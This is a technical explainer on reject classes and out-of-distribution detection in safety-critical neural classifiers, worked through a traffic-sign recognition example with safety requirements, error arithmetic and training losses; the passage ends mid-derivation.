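# Reject classes and out-of-distribution detection in safety-relevant neural classifiers

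## What it means for a classifier to reject an input

A neural classifier is a neural network that sorts inputs into a fixed list of classes. Its developers fit it to a set of labelled examples, the training data. An ordinary classifier then gives one of those labels to every new input, even one that belongs to none of the classes. A reject option is any means by which a classifier can decline to give a label. It matters most where a machine acts on the label and a wrong one can hurt somebody. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) traces the idea to papers by Chow and Hellman in 1970.

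One survey describes a classifier with a reject option as a pair of functions. A predictor h produces a label, and a rejector r determines whether the combined model outputs h(x) or a rejection symbol. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) uses the same construction, and both works separate two grounds for rejecting an input. Ambiguity rejection applies when the correct label is unclear even among the known classes, as with a speed-limit sign too blurred to tell a 30 from an 80. Novelty rejection applies when the training data contained little or nothing like the input. Novelty is harder to prepare for because nobody can collect examples of every kind of unfamiliar input.

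### A traffic-sign classifier and its outputs

Traffic-sign recognition is a convenient example because it has few classes and its consequences are easy to picture. According to the US standards institute NIST's *Use Case Profile for Traffic Sign Recognition*, the function ranges from displaying a sign on the dashboard to having the vehicle respond to it, depending on the level of automation. Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, works through a version for UK roads, in which software cleans up the camera image, draws a box around each object, and passes the contents of each box to a classifier for a label. A car may drive into a junction if it misses a stop sign, or brake and get hit from behind if it mistakes an advertising board for one.

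One example is a car with such a system and a classifier for 43 types of traffic sign, the number in the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark. *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection with Markov Logic Networks* (2025) describes this benchmark, a public collection of about 40,000 images. All counts and scores given for the car are illustrative.

The last layer of the network produces one number per class. These numbers are the logits, z₁ to z_K for K classes, and a higher logit means more support for that class. The softmax function turns them into probabilities:

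pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ), where j runs over all K classes.

Every pₖ is positive, and they sum to one. The classifier returns the class with the largest pₖ. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Mishra, Tailor and Lone, 2026) uses this rule in a working recogniser for 41 classes of Indian road sign.

The formula has no term for "none of these". It divides all the probability among the K known classes, so a type of sign that was not in the training data still gets a known label. Even if the network gave each of the 43 classes the same probability, about 2.3%, the rule would still pick one.

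Softmax also rarely spreads probability evenly across the classes. Its output depends only on the differences between logits. With three classes, logits of 6, 3 and 2 give probabilities of 93.6%, 4.7% and 1.7%. Logits of −4, −7 and −8 give the same probabilities, although every logit is ten points lower. The exponential also turns modest differences between logits into large differences in probability, so a lead of three points makes one class about twenty times as probable as another.

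Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, fed random noise to a network trained to recognise handwritten digits. The probability of its chosen digit averaged 91%. For printed characters from another dataset, the average was 92%. Reading such a figure as "92% sure this is a seven" is plainly wrong, because the probability only compares the digits with one another, on the assumption that the image shows a digit. Hendrycks and Gimpel also found that correctly classified inputs tend to score higher still, so a detector can use the probability even though it is a poor measure of confidence.

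### Familiar and unfamiliar inputs

An input is in-distribution if it comes from the same distribution as the training data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) otherwise. An OOD input can differ from the training distribution in appearance or in content, and what a rejection achieves depends a good deal on which of these differs.

A change in appearance is called covariate shift. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, define it as a change in p(x), the distribution of inputs, while p(y|x), the distribution of labels for a given input, stays the same. Their examples include a model trained on daytime images and used at night, a blurring camera, and more fog than the designers expected. A stop sign in fog is still a stop sign, so it has a correct label, and the classifier may well assign it.

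A change in content, or semantic shift, presents the classifier with something outside its list of classes, such as a type of sign missing from the training data. The classifier cannot label it correctly because the correct label is not among its outputs. Mishra and colleagues filmed one test video to include both known Indian signs in unfamiliar shapes, materials or lettering and sign types missing from their 41 classes. *Metric Learning for Novelty and Anomaly Detection* (2018) adds the case where the step that draws the boxes makes a mistake and the classifier receives something that is not a traffic sign. Such mistakes are probably common in real cars.

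For changes in appearance, no sharp line separates familiar from unfamiliar inputs. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) brightened a standard set of small photographs of animals and vehicles in steps. A classifier's accuracy fell from 93.7% on the originals to 80.4%, then 55.2%, then 37.9%. It is unclear whether the images at the first step are out-of-distribution, since the classifier still gets most of them right. Guérin and colleagues conclude that anyone who builds an OOD test set for this kind of shift has to make a subjective choice. A new sign type is a clearer case, because one can check whether the list of classes includes it.

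### Three boundaries that do not coincide

Engineers draw three regions for different reasons, rather than a single region in which the system works and outside which it should reject every input.

The operational design domain (ODD) is the specified set of conditions under which a system is meant to work, such as roads, weather and lighting. People usually write it down before they collect any data. The training distribution is whatever distribution the training data came from. The model scope, a term from Guérin and colleagues, is the set of inputs x that a classifier f labels correctly, so that f(x) = Ω(x), where Ω(x) is the true label. It is specific to one trained network, and retraining will change it.

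Hawkins's example shows how the ODD and the training distribution can differ. The car is for UK roads, but the data are some 52,000 images from German roads, taken with a different camera. Some images show German signs that aren't found on UK roads, so the developers remove them as outside the ODD. Heavy rain is part of the ODD, but the data contain too little of it, so the developers add synthetic images. The mismatch can be large even in data made for the purpose. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, checked 12,212 training images for a system that finds runways during landing. Only about 64% fell inside the ODD they had specified, and they discarded the rest before training.

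An input can also be outside the training distribution but within the model scope, or the reverse. Suppose our car meets a stop sign in fog thicker than any in its training images, but the octagon is visible enough for the classifier to output "stop". The label is right even though the input is out-of-distribution. If the car then passes a clean 30 sign in good daylight, of a kind that appears hundreds of times in the training data, and the classifier outputs "80", that is an in-distribution error. Hodge and colleagues describe how a classifier can get a whole sign type wrong when developers tune the training for the best overall score and the resulting model fails to learn that sign. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) points out that even the training set often contains examples that the finished classifier gets wrong.

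An input can be inside the operational design domain (ODD) but outside the model scope, as the misread 30 sign is. The opposite happens when a car specified only for daylight correctly labels a stop sign at midnight. The correct label is little reassurance, because other parts of the car may depend on daylight, and the specification gives no grounds for trusting them at night.

Guérin and colleagues argue that a reject option should follow the model scope, because its purpose is to stop wrong labels and unfamiliarity is only a proxy for them. A perfect OOD detector would reject the correct reading in the fog and accept the misread 30. The argument is sound, and it tells developers what to measure in a test where they have the true labels, but it helps less on the road, where nobody has them. Dario and colleagues therefore call the model scope a purely theoretical definition. They keep separate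 monitors (components that watch the classifier in operation and can reject its result) for all three boundaries, and they tried these out on the runway task.

Most of the disagreement about what to reject disappears for sign types missing from the training data. Every label the classifier could give such a sign is wrong, so rejecting unfamiliar signs also rejects errors. The case for rejection is clearest here, but rejecting unfamiliar signs does not help with familiar ones that the classifier misreads.

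### A class for rejects, or a separate detector

A classifier can reject an input by assigning it to a reject class, an extra class numbered K + 1 that developers train on examples belonging to none of the K known classes. Our classifier would then have 44 outputs, and softmax could assign probability to the extra class when the input is a board advertising tyres. Hendrickx and colleagues call this an integrated rejector, because prediction and rejection are part of one model. The two influence each other during training, which can improve both, but engineers cannot separate their effects inside the model. Adding the output to a classifier already in service also requires redesigning and retraining it. Even then, the classifier may not reject inputs unlike the reject examples, since networks can be highly confident far from all their training data.

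The other way is to leave the classifier unchanged and add an OOD detector, a function that scores how unfamiliar an input is and rejects it if the score passes a threshold. The detector may use only the image, before the classifier runs. Hendrickx and colleagues note that such a filter works with any classifier and makes rejections easy to explain, but it cannot take into account which inputs are difficult for the classifier. A detector may instead use the classifier's internal values or its probabilities. It can then reject ambiguous inputs as well, but its quality depends heavily on how well those numbers reflect confidence.

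Safety engineers would put reject classes and out-of-distribution (OOD) detection in different categories. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), the specification that Hawkins applies, devotes a clause to selecting "architectural and development measures". An annex in the August 2024 draft lists examples, including redundancy, training measures, monitoring and ways of handling OOD data. A development measure is a step taken while building the model to make unsafe errors less likely. An architectural measure is a part of the system's structure that catches or limits the errors that still occur.

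A reject class is mainly a development measure, because it works by changing the training data and so the model. If training goes badly, the reject class can fail along with the known classes. A detector becomes an architectural measure once the system has a fallback for rejected inputs, such as slowing down, using another sensor or calling a person. The classifier can then be wrong without the car acting on its error. The two kinds of measure overlap, because developers still have to fit the detector and its threshold to data, and a reject class achieves nothing unless the rest of the car responds to it. Mishra and colleagues' recogniser, for example, has an "unknown" label, but once the software that follows a sign from frame to frame has settled on a real sign type, later "unknown" results do not change that decision.

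According to Hawkins, the specification requires developers to define sufficient measures, of either kind or both, and to argue that the chosen combination is effective. Using a reject class therefore does not justify leaving out the detector.

### Counting acceptances and rejections

Developers can present the results of any rejection mechanism in the same way. Suppose the car's classifier receives 1,000 boxed images, 900 of known sign types in familiar conditions and 100 of sign types absent from the training data.

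| Input | Accepted, label right | Accepted, label wrong | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-distribution | 838 | 17 | 45 | 900 |
| OOD (unknown sign types) | 0 | 20 | 80 | 100 |
| All | 838 | 37 | 125 | 1,000 |

A false acceptance is an out-of-distribution (OOD) input that the system gives a known label. This happens with 20 of the 100 OOD inputs, or 20%. A false rejection is an in-distribution input that the system rejects. This happens with 45 of the 900 in-distribution inputs, or 5%. Coverage is the share of all inputs that get a label, here 875 out of 1,000, or 87.5%.

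The 17 familiar signs with wrong labels are in-distribution errors, not false acceptances or false rejections. A developer who reports only the false acceptance and false rejection rates will miss them, although they make up almost half of the 37 wrong labels that reach the rest of the car. The 45 false rejections may also include signs that the classifier would have mislabelled. If there were 10 of these, rejecting them prevented 10 wrong labels, and only 35 correct readings were lost.

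On those figures, the classifier would have labelled 873 of the 1,000 inputs correctly without a reject option. With one, it rejects 125 inputs and labels 838 of the remaining 875 correctly, an accuracy of 95.8%. Accuracy rises because coverage, the share of inputs that receive a label, falls to 87.5%. Hendrickx and colleagues stress that a system can always raise either one by lowering the other, to the point where it is nearly always right but rarely gives an answer.

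Coverage also depends on how often unknown signs turn up. If they made up 100 in 10,000 images instead of 100 in 1,000, the same two error rates would give 80 rejections of unknown signs and 495 of familiar ones. Coverage would rise to about 94%, and about six in seven rejections would be of signs the classifier had trained on.

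## Specifying what must be rejected and what happens next

Whether rejecting 5% of familiar signs is acceptable depends on what the car does after a rejection and how many signs it can safely miss. Safety engineers work out both from the hazards of driving, ideally before anyone trains a classifier.

### From a hazard to a number

In Hawkins, analysts first decide how many stop signs the whole vehicle may miss per 1,000 miles, then convert this into a probability of missing any single sign. Hawkins gives no figures for this step, but suppose the analysts tolerate one miss every 5,000 miles and the car meets 100 stop signs per 1,000 miles. The car may then miss one sign in 500, so the allowed probability of missing any single sign is 0.2%.

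The camera captures each sign many times as the car approaches, so the designers also decide how many frames must show the sign before the car responds, and how close the car may get first, given its top speed and its worst braking on a bad road. Hawkins derives three requirements from this. The software must correctly detect a stop sign on the car's path in 95% of the frames in which the sign is within 80 metres. It must place the sign within 1.2 metres of its true position. The third requirement is ambiguously worded, but it seems to mean that the software must report no stop sign in more than 99% of the frames where there is none.

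A needless stop may cause a collision from behind or provoke other drivers into sudden overtaking, hence the limit on false detections. That limit is looser than it looks, because at ten frames a second, a 1% error rate could produce a false stop sign every ten seconds. The car would therefore need to detect the sign in several frames, or check the detection against its GPS position, before braking.

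None of the three requirements mentions rejection. Hawkins's design handles it earlier, in the step that cleans up the camera image. That step may discard images that are too dark or noisy, or that come from a damaged camera, and a discarded image could put the whole vehicle into a safe state. A sharp picture of an unknown sign would still pass this check.

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) derives an explicit requirement to reject unfamiliar inputs from a hazard analysis. SMIRK is a pedestrian emergency braking system that its developers built and tested in a simulator. The two hazards they identified were missing a pedestrian and "ghost braking" for something else. They judged that a driver could usually make up for a missed pedestrian by braking, but could not counteract ghost braking. They therefore set one requirement to identify pedestrians when a collision is less than four seconds away,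 and another to reject false positives that do not resemble the training data.

### A rejected stop sign is also a missed one

Hawkins's 95% refers to correct detections, so the remaining 5% must cover every frame in which the software fails to draw a box around the stop sign, gives it the wrong label or rejects it. A detector that rejects 5% of real stop signs leaves no allowance for the other two errors.

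This mistake is easy to make because researchers customarily evaluate detectors at a threshold that rejects 5% of valid inputs. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) lists the share of invalid inputs caught at that threshold among the usual measures. Developers who use the same setting in the car leave no allowance for other errors.

Rejections reduce the share of correct readings slightly less when some fall on frames that the classifier would have misread anyway. In an illustrative set of 1,000 frames that each contain a stop sign, the software fails to box 20 signs and mislabels another 20, which leaves 960 correct readings. A detector then rejects 5% of the 980 boxed signs, or 49. If 9 of these were mislabelled, the car loses 40 correct readings and is left with 920, or 92%. To keep the share at 95%, the detector could reject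 only 10 correctly read signs, about 1%.

A stricter detector makes it easier to meet the limit on false detections, because the car cannot mistake a rejected advertising board for a stop sign, but it also makes the car miss more real signs. The right threshold depends on how serious each kind of error is, though the specification can at least state both limits. Hodge and colleagues recommend setting a measurable target, a maximum false positive rate at a given true positive rate, instead of asking for "a robust OOD detector". For the car, this might mean rejecting at least 80% of unknown signs and no more than 1% of familiar ones.

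### Several chances to read each sign

The conflict eases if the car can miss some frames and still respond to the sign. At 50 km/h a car covers almost 14 metres a second, and with gentle braking (3 metres per second squared) it needs 32 metres to stop. If the sign comes into range at 80 metres, the car can travel 48 metres, or about three and a half seconds, before it must brake. A camera taking ten frames a second captures about 34 frames in that time. At 80 km/h, the same braking takes 82 metres, so there are no spare frames.

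Suppose the car responds when at least three frames out of five show a stop sign, and that each frame fails, through an error or a rejection, with probability 5%. If the failures are independent, the probability of missing the sign is

10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² + 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵ ≈ 0.0012,

or 0.12%, which is within the illustrative allowance of 0.2%. If rejections raise the failure rate to 10% per frame, the car misses 0.86% of signs, more than four times the allowance. The designers could then ask for only two frames out of five, which brings the figure down to 0.05%. But with a 1% false detection rate per frame, this would make phantom stop signs about a hundred times as frequent. It would also break the 95% rule for single frames, so the developers would have to renegotiate that requirement with the engineers responsible for the whole vehicle, a step for which Hawkins's process allows.

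All of this arithmetic assumes independence. *How Does Perception Affect Safety* (2023) makes the same assumption when it models how many frames an algorithm needs to detect a person. In *The missing link*, Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021) explain why the assumption can fail, using the example of a car waiting to turn left that repeatedly misjudges the position of an oncoming vehicle. They treat errors caused by precipitation as independent from frame to frame, but a problem caused by the oncoming vehicle's reflective surface persists across frames. They therefore use a different formula for each condition to calculate the chance of a dangerous sequence from single-frame errors.

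Rejections for unfamiliarity probably repeat from frame to frame, as in the reflective car example, because a sign with a sticker across it, or a design missing from the training data, looks just as strange in every frame. If 5% of stop signs are so defaced that the detector always rejects them, and the software reads all the others perfectly, it meets the 95% requirement exactly, provided every sign appears in the same number of frames. Yet the car misses one stop sign in 20, whereas independent failures at the same rate would make it miss about one in 860.

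A specification can guard against this by limiting misses over sequences as well as in single frames. SMIRK's developers require that in 99% of sequences of five images, taken at ten a second, the system does not miss any pedestrian within 80 metres in more than one image. If the system missed a pedestrian in 7% of images, and the misses were independent, about 4% of sequences would contain two or more misses, which is well above the 1% allowed. For stop signs, counting whole approaches would be better still, since the hazard is passing the sign without stopping.

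### Choices to record

Hodge and colleagues place these decisions at the specification stage because the vehicle's response to unfamiliar data determines what its detector must find. The entries below are illustrative.

| Choice | Possible entry for the traffic-sign car |
|---|---|
| Inputs to reject | Sign types outside the 43 classes; objects that are not signs; images too dark or damaged to use |
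| Unfamiliar inputs to tolerate | Known signs that are faded, tilted or partly hidden but still legible, in any weather the ODD includes |
| Time to decide | Before the car reaches the last point at which it can brake gently |
| Fallback | Slow down and look again; if the sign is still unreadable, use map data or keep to the lower speed |
| Limit on use | No more than one slow-down per 100 km because of familiar signs |

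The entry for tolerated inputs prevents the system from rejecting unfamiliar images that the classifier reads correctly, such as the stop sign in thick fog. To justify tolerating these images, the developers have to test the classifier in such fog. If it fails, they can add training data or take thick fog out of the ODD.

The fallback determines how much harm a rejection does. After a rejection, the car still has a box around an object that the classifier could not read and can respond to it, whereas after a miss it has no record of the sign. The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) describes a vehicle that cannot identify an object 100 metres ahead. The vehicle should slow down and move closer, or turn up its headlights at night, because a better view may let it identify the object. Rejecting a stop sign still counts as a miss under Hawkins's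 requirement, but a car that treats an unreadable octagon as a possible stop sign doesn't drive into the junction.

A closer look does little for a sign type the classifier never learned, though it helps when the sign is blurred. Ferreira and colleagues advise that the response to a new kind of object should not depend on getting a better prediction later. For degraded images, they list remedies such as removing noise or switching to a backup sensor. They also suggest using a broader label, such as "vehicle" when the model cannot distinguish a car from a truck. The traffic-sign car could similarly report that a sign is a speed limit when it cannot read the number. To choose between these responses, the car needs some indication of why the sign was rejected, so a single yes-or-no output may not be enough.

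Limiting how often the fallback is used matters for safety as well as comfort. If the car passes 200 signs on a 50 km trip and slows down for 5% of them, it slows down ten times, each time with some risk that the driver behind reacts late. SMIRK avoids this risk because its fallback is not to brake for a rejected object, which leaves the driver in charge. The same fallback would be much harder to defend in a driverless car.

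### When stopping is not safe

For some machines, the choice of fallback is easy. Ferreira and colleagues describe an industrial robot that must not hit people. Its monitor compares the distance to the nearest obstacle with the robot's braking distance. Stopping such a robot has little consequence beyond lost time.

Ferreira and colleagues note that the usual fallbacks for complex vehicles are to return control to a human driver, which is dangerous when the situation calls for a quick reaction, or to brake hard, which may be unsafe on a motorway. *Proceedings of the 3rd International Workshop on Autonomous Systems Safety* (2023) similarly concludes from events involving robotaxis in San Francisco that stopping is not always the safest way to fail. The fallback for the traffic-sign car may therefore have to vary with speed and traffic. Ferreira and colleagues complain that most research on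 monitoring covers detection but not the response.

An aircraft on approach cannot stop. Dario and colleagues tested their three monitors on 2,212 simulated runway images, and the runway detector was wrong on about 20% of them. Together, the monitors rejected nearly half of these errors, but they also rejected images on which the detector was right. These false rejections made up 31% of the test set, bringing the total rejected to about four images in ten.

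Some of that loss was deliberate. The monitor for the operational design domain, used alone, rejected correct results on 16% of images because the aircraft was outside the specified approach path. It should reject fewer when the aircraft keeps to the path. Dario and colleagues still judge the availability too low for a safety-critical system. A pilot can break off a landing and climb away, but not every time the software rejects an image. The aircraft therefore needs another way to find its position, and the specification has to state how long it may rely on that alone. An average rejection rate over separate images is not enough to set this limit, because ten rejections in a row are far more serious than ten scattered ones.

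### Unknowns that no list can cover

Nobody can list everything the car has never seen. The National Academies call collecting novel inputs "paradoxical" because once developers have examples of a new object, they will usually want to train the system on them, and then the object is no longer novel. A practical list can be short. SMIRK's developers named five basic shapes as out-of-distribution objects (spheres, cubes, cones, pyramids and cylinders) and kept the cubes and pyramids for final verification, so those two were new to the system at that stage. This is a fair test of whether rejection carries over to new shapes, but it doesn't cover other objects found on real roads, such as deer and blowing plastic bags.

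Given this objection, developers cannot claim to have listed every unknown. The specification is still useful, because much of it concerns things they do know. They can list the classes the system may accept, limit how many familiar inputs it may reject, and measure both. They can also name the variations they expect. The National Academies suggest changing the size, colour and speed of other vehicles, and developers could also vary the shape, lettering and damage of signs. A cautious fallback can also work even if no one predicted the object that triggers it.

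Developers can also reserve part of the permissible risk for hazards they have missed. Salay and colleagues divide the permissible probability of a crash caused by misperception among the known hazards and keep a share for unknown ones. They suggest sizing that share from a US catalogue of crash scenarios, which covers 99.4% of reported light-vehicle crashes and so leaves 0.6%. They acknowledge that this assumes data on human crashes apply to automated vehicles. That assumption is weak here, because an automated vehicle may stop for an advertising board that it mistakes for a stop sign, which few human drivers have ever done.

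Testing before deployment also cannot show that the chosen examples represent the novelties the car will meet. The National Academies therefore want systems to keep detecting new kinds of object in service, so that developers can collect data on them and retrain. For the traffic-sign car, that means storing rejected images and naming a reviewer for them. Those images will not include any that the car wrongly accepted, so the reviewer also needs a sample of accepted images.

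## Training the classifier with a reject class

Developers can use reject examples, meaning images that the car should reject, to train a reject class. They can also use them to train the classifier to spread its probability evenly over the known classes when it sees such an image, or to train a separate output that only distinguishes familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones. Researchers disagree about which method works best, and much of the disagreement comes from differences in their reject examples.

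### The loss for K + 1 classes

Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce a loss, a number that grows as the outputs get worse. Most classifiers use the cross-entropy loss. For a single example, it is −log p(y | x), where p(y | x) is the probability the network assigns to the correct class y for input x. The loss is 0.01 when that probability is 99% and 4.6 when it is 1%.

With the reject class as class K + 1, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2017), in *Training Confidence-calibrated Classifiers for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples*, write the loss as a sum of two averages:

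L = mean over known examples of [−log p(y | x)] + mean over reject examples of [−log p(K + 1 | x)]

Each training step pushes every logit up or down in proportion to its target probability minus its current one. Suppose the network gives an advertising board labelled "reject" 90% for "stop", 8% for "no entry", 1% for "reject" and 1% for everything else. The step pushes the reject logit up with strength 0.99 and the "stop" logit down with strength 0.90. If a real stop sign gets 3% for "reject", its step pushes the reject logit down with strength 0.03. Both kinds of image therefore affect the reject logit and the internal features that the network computes for all its classes.

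Developers also have to decide how much weight to give the reject examples in the loss. In the formula above, they make up half of the loss, however many there are. *Large-Scale Evaluation of Open-Set Image Classification Techniques* (Bisgin, Palechor and colleagues, 2024) instead weights the images so that every class counts equally. With 43 sign types and one reject class, the reject examples would make up 1/44 of the loss. Giving them a larger share should make the network reject more unknown signs, but also more familiar ones.

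In operation, the simplest rule is to reject an input when "reject" is the most probable class. Developers can also set a threshold on the reject probability, or ignore it and reject an input when no known class has a high probability. These rules can give different results. If an image gets 20% for "reject" and 40% each for the 30 and 80 speed-limit signs, the first rule accepts it even though the two signs are equally probable, while the last rule can reject it.

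Thulasidasan, Thapa and colleagues (2021), in *An Effective Baseline for Robustness to Distributional Shift*, trained a reject class on a large, uncurated set of outliers. This approach often beat more complicated methods by a wide margin on a range of image and text benchmarks. They propose it as a baseline for later work.

### Two other ways to use reject examples

Uniform-output training keeps the K known classes and adds no new output. Its target for a reject example is a probability of 1/K for every class, or about 2.3% for each of 43 sign types. Lee and colleagues call the resulting formula the confidence loss:

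L = mean over known examples of [−log p(y | x)] + β × mean over reject examples of [KL(U ‖ p)]

Here U is the uniform distribution, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the network's probabilities p are from U. The number β weights the second term. The system rejects an input when the highest probability in p falls below a threshold.

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, apply the idea with large collections of real images. They use cross-entropy to the uniform distribution, which differs from the divergence only by a constant and so leads to the same training. In one test on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, an ordinary classifier had to reject 34.9% of familiar images to catch 95% of unfamiliar ones. After ten more passes through the data with outlier exposure, it had to reject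 9.5%.

The remaining method is a binary classifier that labels each input "in" or "out". It converts a single logit g(x) to a probability that the input is familiar, p(in | x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−g(x))). Its loss is −log p(in | x) for known examples and −log(1 − p(in | x)) for reject examples. Developers can train it as a separate network, or attach it to the main classifier's last internal layer so that the two tasks share most of their weights.

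| Method | Outputs for 43 sign types | Target for a reject example | Usual rule for rejecting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reject class | 44, in one softmax | 100% for "reject" | "Reject" is the most probable class, or passes a threshold |
| Uniform output | 43, in one softmax | 2.3% for every sign type | Highest probability is below a threshold |
| Binary classifier | 43 in a softmax, plus one separate output | 0% for "in" | Probability of "in" is below a threshold |

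A shared binary classifier resembles a reject class because both add one output to the same network. However, the network predicts "reject" only when the reject logit exceeds the largest known-class logit, whereas the binary logit is not compared with the sign-type logits.

### Why networks grow confident far from their data

No collection of reject examples covers every possible input, so a network's behavior where it has no examples matters. In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved a result about this behavior for networks built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), a very common component that outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise.

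Each ReLU is therefore either on or off. As long as none of them switches, the network only multiplies by fixed numbers and adds constants, so every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant. The switching points divide the input space into a finite number of flat-sided regions, and each logit has one such formula in each region.

Multiplying any input x by a growing number α moves it away from the origin in a straight line. The regions are convex, so the line cannot re-enter a region it has left. Since there are finitely many regions, the line eventually enters one that it never leaves. From then on, the logit of class k is α·sₖ + aₖ, where sₖ is its slope in that direction and aₖ is a constant. The gap between two logits keeps growing with α unless their slopes are equal. Softmax depends only on these gaps, so the probability of the class with the largest slope approaches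 100%.

The theorem requires that no two classes have identical weights in any region, a condition that Hein and colleagues consider very weak. It then holds for almost every direction; the exceptions are those in which two classes tie for the steepest slope.

Suppose a classifier has one input number x and two classes, with logits 2x and x. The probability of the first class is 1 / (1 + exp(−x)), which is 0.73 at x = 1 and over 0.9999 at x = 10. If the training data all lie between 0 and 2, they don't support such high confidence at x = 10. Dividing the logits by a constant, a common way of lowering confidence, only moves the problem to larger inputs. If the constant is 10, the classifier reaches the same confidence at x = 100.

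Suppose training adds a reject class with logit 3x − 5. At x = 1 the three logits are 2, 1 and −2, and the reject class gets about 1% of the probability. Its probability equals that of the first class at x = 5 and exceeds 99% at x = 10. Far from its data, the classifier still assigns extremely high probability to one class, but that class is now the reject class.

A reject logit with a slope of 1.5 is never the largest logit far from zero, whatever constant is added to it. With the logit 1.5x + 10, the reject class has the largest logit everywhere between 0 and 20, so a test in that range would not reveal the problem. Beyond 20 the first class has the largest logit, and by x = 40 its probability is over 0.9999. The logit 3x − 5 is the largest far to the right, but at x = −10 the logits are −20, −10 and −35, so the network chooses the second class. To reject on both sides, the network needs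 something like 3|x| − 5, which it can build from two ReLUs. Training isn't guaranteed to find such a function, because the loss depends only on the outputs at the training examples.

Uniform-output training is harder in this example because the two known classes stay equally probable far from the data only if their slopes are exactly equal. Slopes of 2 and 1.99 give the class with the steeper slope a probability of 50.2% at x = 1 but over 99.99% at x = 1,000. A reject class only needs a steeper slope than the others, by any margin. A binary classifier also needs only an inequality, since its logit has to fall in every direction away from the data. If the logit rises in any direction, the classifier will give strange inputs far in that direction a probability near 1 of being familiar.

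### Two classes in a plane

Vernekar, Gaurav and colleagues (2019), in *Analysis of Confident-Classifiers for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, tested this argument on points in the plane. The two known classes were Gaussian clouds centred at (−10, 0) and (10, 0), with a standard deviation of 1 in each direction. Any point more than three standard deviations from both centres counted as OOD. The test area was a square from −50 to 50 on both axes, and only about 0.6% of it was in-distribution. Vernekar and colleagues trained ReLU networks with two hidden layers of 500 units, some with the confidence loss and some with a reject class.

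In one experiment, all the reject examples lay close to the two clouds, but the test points came from the whole square outside the clouds, so many were much further out than anything in the training data. The network with the confidence loss was highly confident about many of these distant points, so no threshold on its confidence could separate them from familiar ones. The network with a reject class put the distant points in that class.

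In the other experiment, the reject examples came from the whole square, as the test points did. Both networks then separated familiar points from unfamiliar ones well, and Vernekar and colleagues found neither clearly better.

The pattern held across different numbers of hidden units and input dimensions. It also appeared with sigmoid units, whose outputs are bounded, although fewer distant points received high confidence. This suggests that the ReLU theorem explains only part of the effect.

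Vernekar and colleagues recommend a reject class when the reject examples lie near the edge of the known data, but say they cannot guarantee that the trained classifier will choose it everywhere outside that data. Their evidence comes from two-dimensional data, where examples can surround a class completely. A small colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 dimensions, so surrounding even one type of sign with examples is much harder.

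Both papers acknowledge that the theorem does not directly apply to real images, because pixel brightness has a maximum and an image cannot be scaled up forever. In the one-dimensional example, limiting x to the range from 0 to 1 would cap the confidence at 0.73. The limit offers little protection if the network is steep, however, because logits of 20x and 10x already give a confidence over 0.9999 at x = 1. Vernekar and colleagues likewise found their confident errors inside a bounded square. For images, Hein and colleagues use a form of uniform-output training on noise, in which each step first alters the noise to make the network as confident as possible.

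### Results that favour uniform output

Lee and colleagues had run a similar test in two dimensions and found that training for uniform output worked with nearby reject examples. They drew 100 points from a square reaching 20 units from the origin, and the trained network was confident only around the known classes, even when they plotted its output to 50 units. When they spread the 100 points over the square reaching 50 units, the network stayed overconfident near the known classes. They expected that more points would have fixed this, which would fit Vernekar and colleagues' result for the whole square. The two groups' results with nearby examples are harder to reconcile. They may differ because Lee and colleagues' points filled a broad area, while Vernekar and colleagues' points lay close to the known classes.

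Lee and colleagues also compared the two losses on images, where the reject class did worse. The known classes were the ten in CIFAR-10, and the reject examples were photographs of house numbers. (Their text swaps these roles, but their reported accuracies match this arrangement.) Both networks were almost perfect at recognising new pictures of house numbers as unfamiliar.

They then tested the networks on other kinds of photograph. They measured AUROC, the probability that a detector scores a random unfamiliar input as stranger than a random familiar one. Guessing gives 50%. On a set of 200 varied object classes, the reject class reached 5.2% and uniform output reached 31.8%. Both did worse than guessing and worse than a network trained without reject examples, which reached 39.6%. With a more elaborate detection score, the reject class reached 47.3% and uniform output reached 70.6%.

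Lee and colleagues attribute this to the reject class overfitting to its examples. The reject output may have learned only to recognise house numbers, and unfamiliar photographs resemble those even less than familiar ones do. Vernekar and colleagues suggest that the reject examples were generated images that did not follow the boundary of the known data. That doesn't fit this test, since house numbers are real photographs, but the point about the boundary may still apply, because images of house numbers hardly surround a set of images of animals and vehicles.

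Hendrycks and colleagues also found classifiers with a reject class "not as competitive" as those with uniform output. They report this in one sentence of their discussion, without figures, so it is weaker evidence than their main results. Their reject examples came from large and varied collections, and Vernekar and colleagues concede that their own argument gives no reason to prefer a reject class in that case.

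### How far the methods estimate the same thing

Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues (2022), in *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection*, worked out what each method would output with perfect training and unlimited data. They express the result using p(in | x), the probability that an input x came from the known data and not from the reject examples, and p(k | x, in), the probability of class k given that x came from the known data.

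A perfectly trained binary classifier outputs p(in | x). A perfect reject class has a probability of 1 − p(in | x), which carries the same information, and each known class k gets p(in | x) × p(k | x, in). Uniform-output training mixes the same two ingredients. At any input, its target is the true label with weight p(in | x) and the uniform distribution with the remaining weight, so the best possible output for class k is

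p(in | x) × p(k | x, in) + (1 − p(in | x)) / K.

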